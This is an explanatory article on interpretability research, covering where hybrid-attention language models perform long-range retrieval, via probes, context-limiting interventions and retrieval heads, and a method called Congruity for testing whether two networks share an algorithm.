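Researchers can sometimes find the parts of a language model responsible for one step of its algorithm, though nobody can write out the whole algorithm. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, published in June 2026 by researchers at Tsinghua University and OpenBMB, identifies the parts responsible for long-range retrieval.

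The researchers trained a Transformer and six hybrids, which alternate full-attention layers with layers that need less computation. In three hybrids, those other layers could attend only to the last 128, 512 or 2,048 tokens. In the remaining three, they used Mamba-2, Gated DeltaNet or Lightning Attention (a linear attention with a constant decay rate), all of which have a fixed-size memory. They trained all seven designs on the same data with the same settings, using texts of up to 16,000 tokens.

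The main comparison covered four sizes, from 15 to 104 million parameters (not counting the table of token vectors), and six amounts of training. For each design, the researchers fitted a curve to the results:

L(N, D) = aN^(−α) + bD^(−β)

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted separately for each design. They used the curves to predict results for models with 477 million parameters. The predicted validation losses of all seven designs almost coincided throughout training. The researchers then did the same for LongPPL, the perplexity on tokens that need distant context. Here the designs were far apart early in training, with the 2,048-token window clearly the worst, and came together as training continued.

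These curves are mostly extrapolations. To check the predictions, the researchers trained only the Transformer and the hybrid with the 128-token window at the larger size. The validation texts averaged only 498 tokens and so could hardly test long-range retrieval, which makes the agreement in validation loss less surprising. For LongPPL, the researchers used government reports averaging about 13,300 tokens, but only 78 tokens per report (0.6%) counted towards the score.

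To find out which layers carry distant information, the researchers limited either the full-attention layers or the other layers in trained hybrids to roughly the last 2,048 tokens. In attention layers, they masked older tokens. They couldn't do this in layers with a fixed-size memory, so they repeatedly reset the memory to zero and reran the text, with each prediction drawing on about 2,049 to 3,072 earlier tokens. Limiting the full-attention layers raised LongPPL sharply in every hybrid, while limiting the other layers barely changed it.

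Limiting the more efficient layers was bound to have little effect on the three window hybrids, because their windows never reach back further than 2,048 tokens. The small effect is informative for the other three hybrids, whose memories could have carried information from much further back. The researchers had reduced the memory dimensions of the Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet layers to keep the models similar in size, so larger memories might have carried more. The experiment also doesn't restrict short-range processing, so the more efficient layers may still help build the queries for the lookup, as *Who Asks, Who Answers* found.

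### Probes and interventions

The researchers also used probes to find the layer at which the retrieved information appears. They hid one of eight possible numbers in a text of 16,000 tokens and asked for it at the end. For each layer, they trained a linear classifier to identify the number from the activations at the last token. Random guessing would give 12.5% accuracy. The table shows the layer at which accuracy rose most for each hybrid.

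| Cheaper layers in the hybrid | Probe accuracy before this layer | After it |
|---|---|---|
| 128-token window | 33.1% | 76.6% |
| 512-token window | 28.3% | 86.2% |
| 2,048-token window | 32.6% | 69.0% |
| Lightning Attention | 23.0% | 67.0% |
| Mamba-2 | 15.1% | 61.7% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 27.1% | 74.4% |

In all six hybrids, this was a full-attention layer near the middle of the network, and accuracy fell at the cheaper layer that followed.

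A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. Suppose a layer stores the number in one coordinate and all later layers ignore that coordinate. The probe would always be right, but deleting the coordinate wouldn't change any of the model's answers. To show that a model uses the information, a researcher has to change or remove it and see what happens to the output. Limiting the layers' access to earlier text was such an intervention, so it is the better evidence that the hybrids depend on full attention for distant context.

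A failed probe doesn't show that the information is absent, because a different classifier may be able to extract it. On the activations of one layer of the Transformer, a linear classifier scored 95.3%, but a random forest scored 18.4% and a nearest-neighbour classifier 13.8%, hardly better than chance.

Interventions can also mislead. Cutting off most of the text gives a model input unlike its training data, so some of the damage may come from the disruption itself. If two parts of a network can do the same job, disabling only one may have no effect, even though the model normally uses both. These problems are less of a concern in the hybrids because the probes and the intervention point to the same layers.

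### Retrieval heads

The researchers then identified retrieval heads, the attention heads that put most weight on the hidden number when the model is about to answer. They looked for these heads only in the full-attention layers, so finding them there is not evidence of where retrieval happens. But tracking the heads during training helps explain why the hybrids learned retrieval at different speeds.

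In the hybrid with the 2,048-token window, the retrieval heads' attention stayed spread over many tokens for longer, and their weights took longer to settle. In a separate set of training runs, this design's main retrieval head received little training signal for about the first 1,500 steps. The researchers attribute this to the wide window, which already supplies most of what the model needs to predict the next token, so the full-attention layers gain little from learning to attend further back. They call this "Large-Window Laziness".

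If this account is right, a change that helps the full-attention layers should improve retrieval, even if it hardly affects the loss. To test this, the researchers removed the position encoding from the full-attention layers of the hybrid with the 128-token window. Its validation loss barely changed. The table gives average scores for models with 0.22 and 0.66 billion total parameters, trained on about 100 billion tokens.

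| Model | 19 short benchmarks, 0.22B | 8 retrieval tests, 0.22B | 19 short benchmarks, 0.66B | 8 retrieval tests, 0.66B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 38.1 | 36.0 | 40.5 | 67.1 |
| Hybrid | 38.0 | 49.6 | 41.3 | 65.9 |
| Hybrid without position encoding in full attention | 37.9 | 67.8 | 41.3 | 82.3 |

The change raised the hybrid's retrieval scores by 18 points at one model size and 16 at the other, and barely changed its scores on the short benchmarks. The study doesn't estimate how much scores vary between random seeds, but similar gains at two sizes are unlikely to be due to chance.

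The six hybrids seem to retrieve distant tokens in broadly the same way, using full-attention layers near the middle of the network. The experiments don't show whether the heads in different hybrids rely on the same cues. Testing that would require exchanging or altering what the heads read. Pure fixed-state models have no full-attention layers, so any that retrieve distant facts must use a different method, even at this broad level.

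### Comparing algorithms without naming them

All these methods require someone to propose an algorithm or a step to look for. Sun and Toneva (2026) try to avoid this in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. They treat two explanations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. In principle, a researcher can then compare the sets of networks that fit each explanation without knowing what the explanations are.

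Their test, called Congruity, approximates this for two models and one task:

1. Find parts of each model that don't affect its performance on the task, such as attention heads that can be disabled without harm.
2. Alter these parts to create variants, which should still use the same algorithm as the original.
3. Check whether each model's representations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other model, judging closeness by how well a linear transformation turns one set into the other.

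Each round makes one comparison for each model. If s is the number of times that a model is at least as close to its own variant, over n rounds, the score is

Congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

If the models share an algorithm, each should be closer to its own variant about half the time, so s is about n and the score is about 1. If each is always closer to its own variant, s = 2n and the score is 0. If the models are closer to their own variants in 15 of the 20 comparisons from ten rounds, the score is 0.5.

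Sun and Toneva first tested this on models whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They devised six procedures, four based on sorting the list and two on counting or looking for duplicates. For each procedure, they made 100 Transformers with different sizes and weights. All 600 models were at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high between models that used the same procedure. It averaged 0.43 between models that used different sorting procedures and 0.01 between the sorting models and the others, so the score also reflected how different the procedures were.

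They then compared models from GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of language models, ranging from 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters. The models had to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with the right name. Earlier studies had found that models within each family solve this task in a consistent way, but that the two families solve it differently. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them.

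This agrees with the earlier studies, but the families also differ in training data and tokenizer, which could make their representations less similar even if both used the same steps. A difference in architecture might have the same effect, but Sun and Toneva tested only Transformers.

They also prove bounds that relate differences between explanations to differences between representations. One of these bounds weakens when very different networks can all fit the same explanation, so a close match between representations shows less when the explanation is more general.

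The method requires finding parts of the model that don't matter for the task, which limits how far it can scale. For a narrow task, finding these parts is easier than working out a complete circuit. But Sun and Toneva note that a search for the parts relevant to next-token prediction in general may return the whole model, leaving nothing to vary. They therefore compared how GPT-2 predicts particular kinds of token with how it labels parts of speech. Congruity was 0.48 over all tokens, and significantly higher for closing brackets and quotation marks and for punctuation that ends a sentence.

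A high score doesn't show what the shared algorithm is, and the level of description at which the score applies depends on which parts of the models the researcher alters. Two researchers who alter different parts of the same pair of models could therefore reach different conclusions without either making a mistake.
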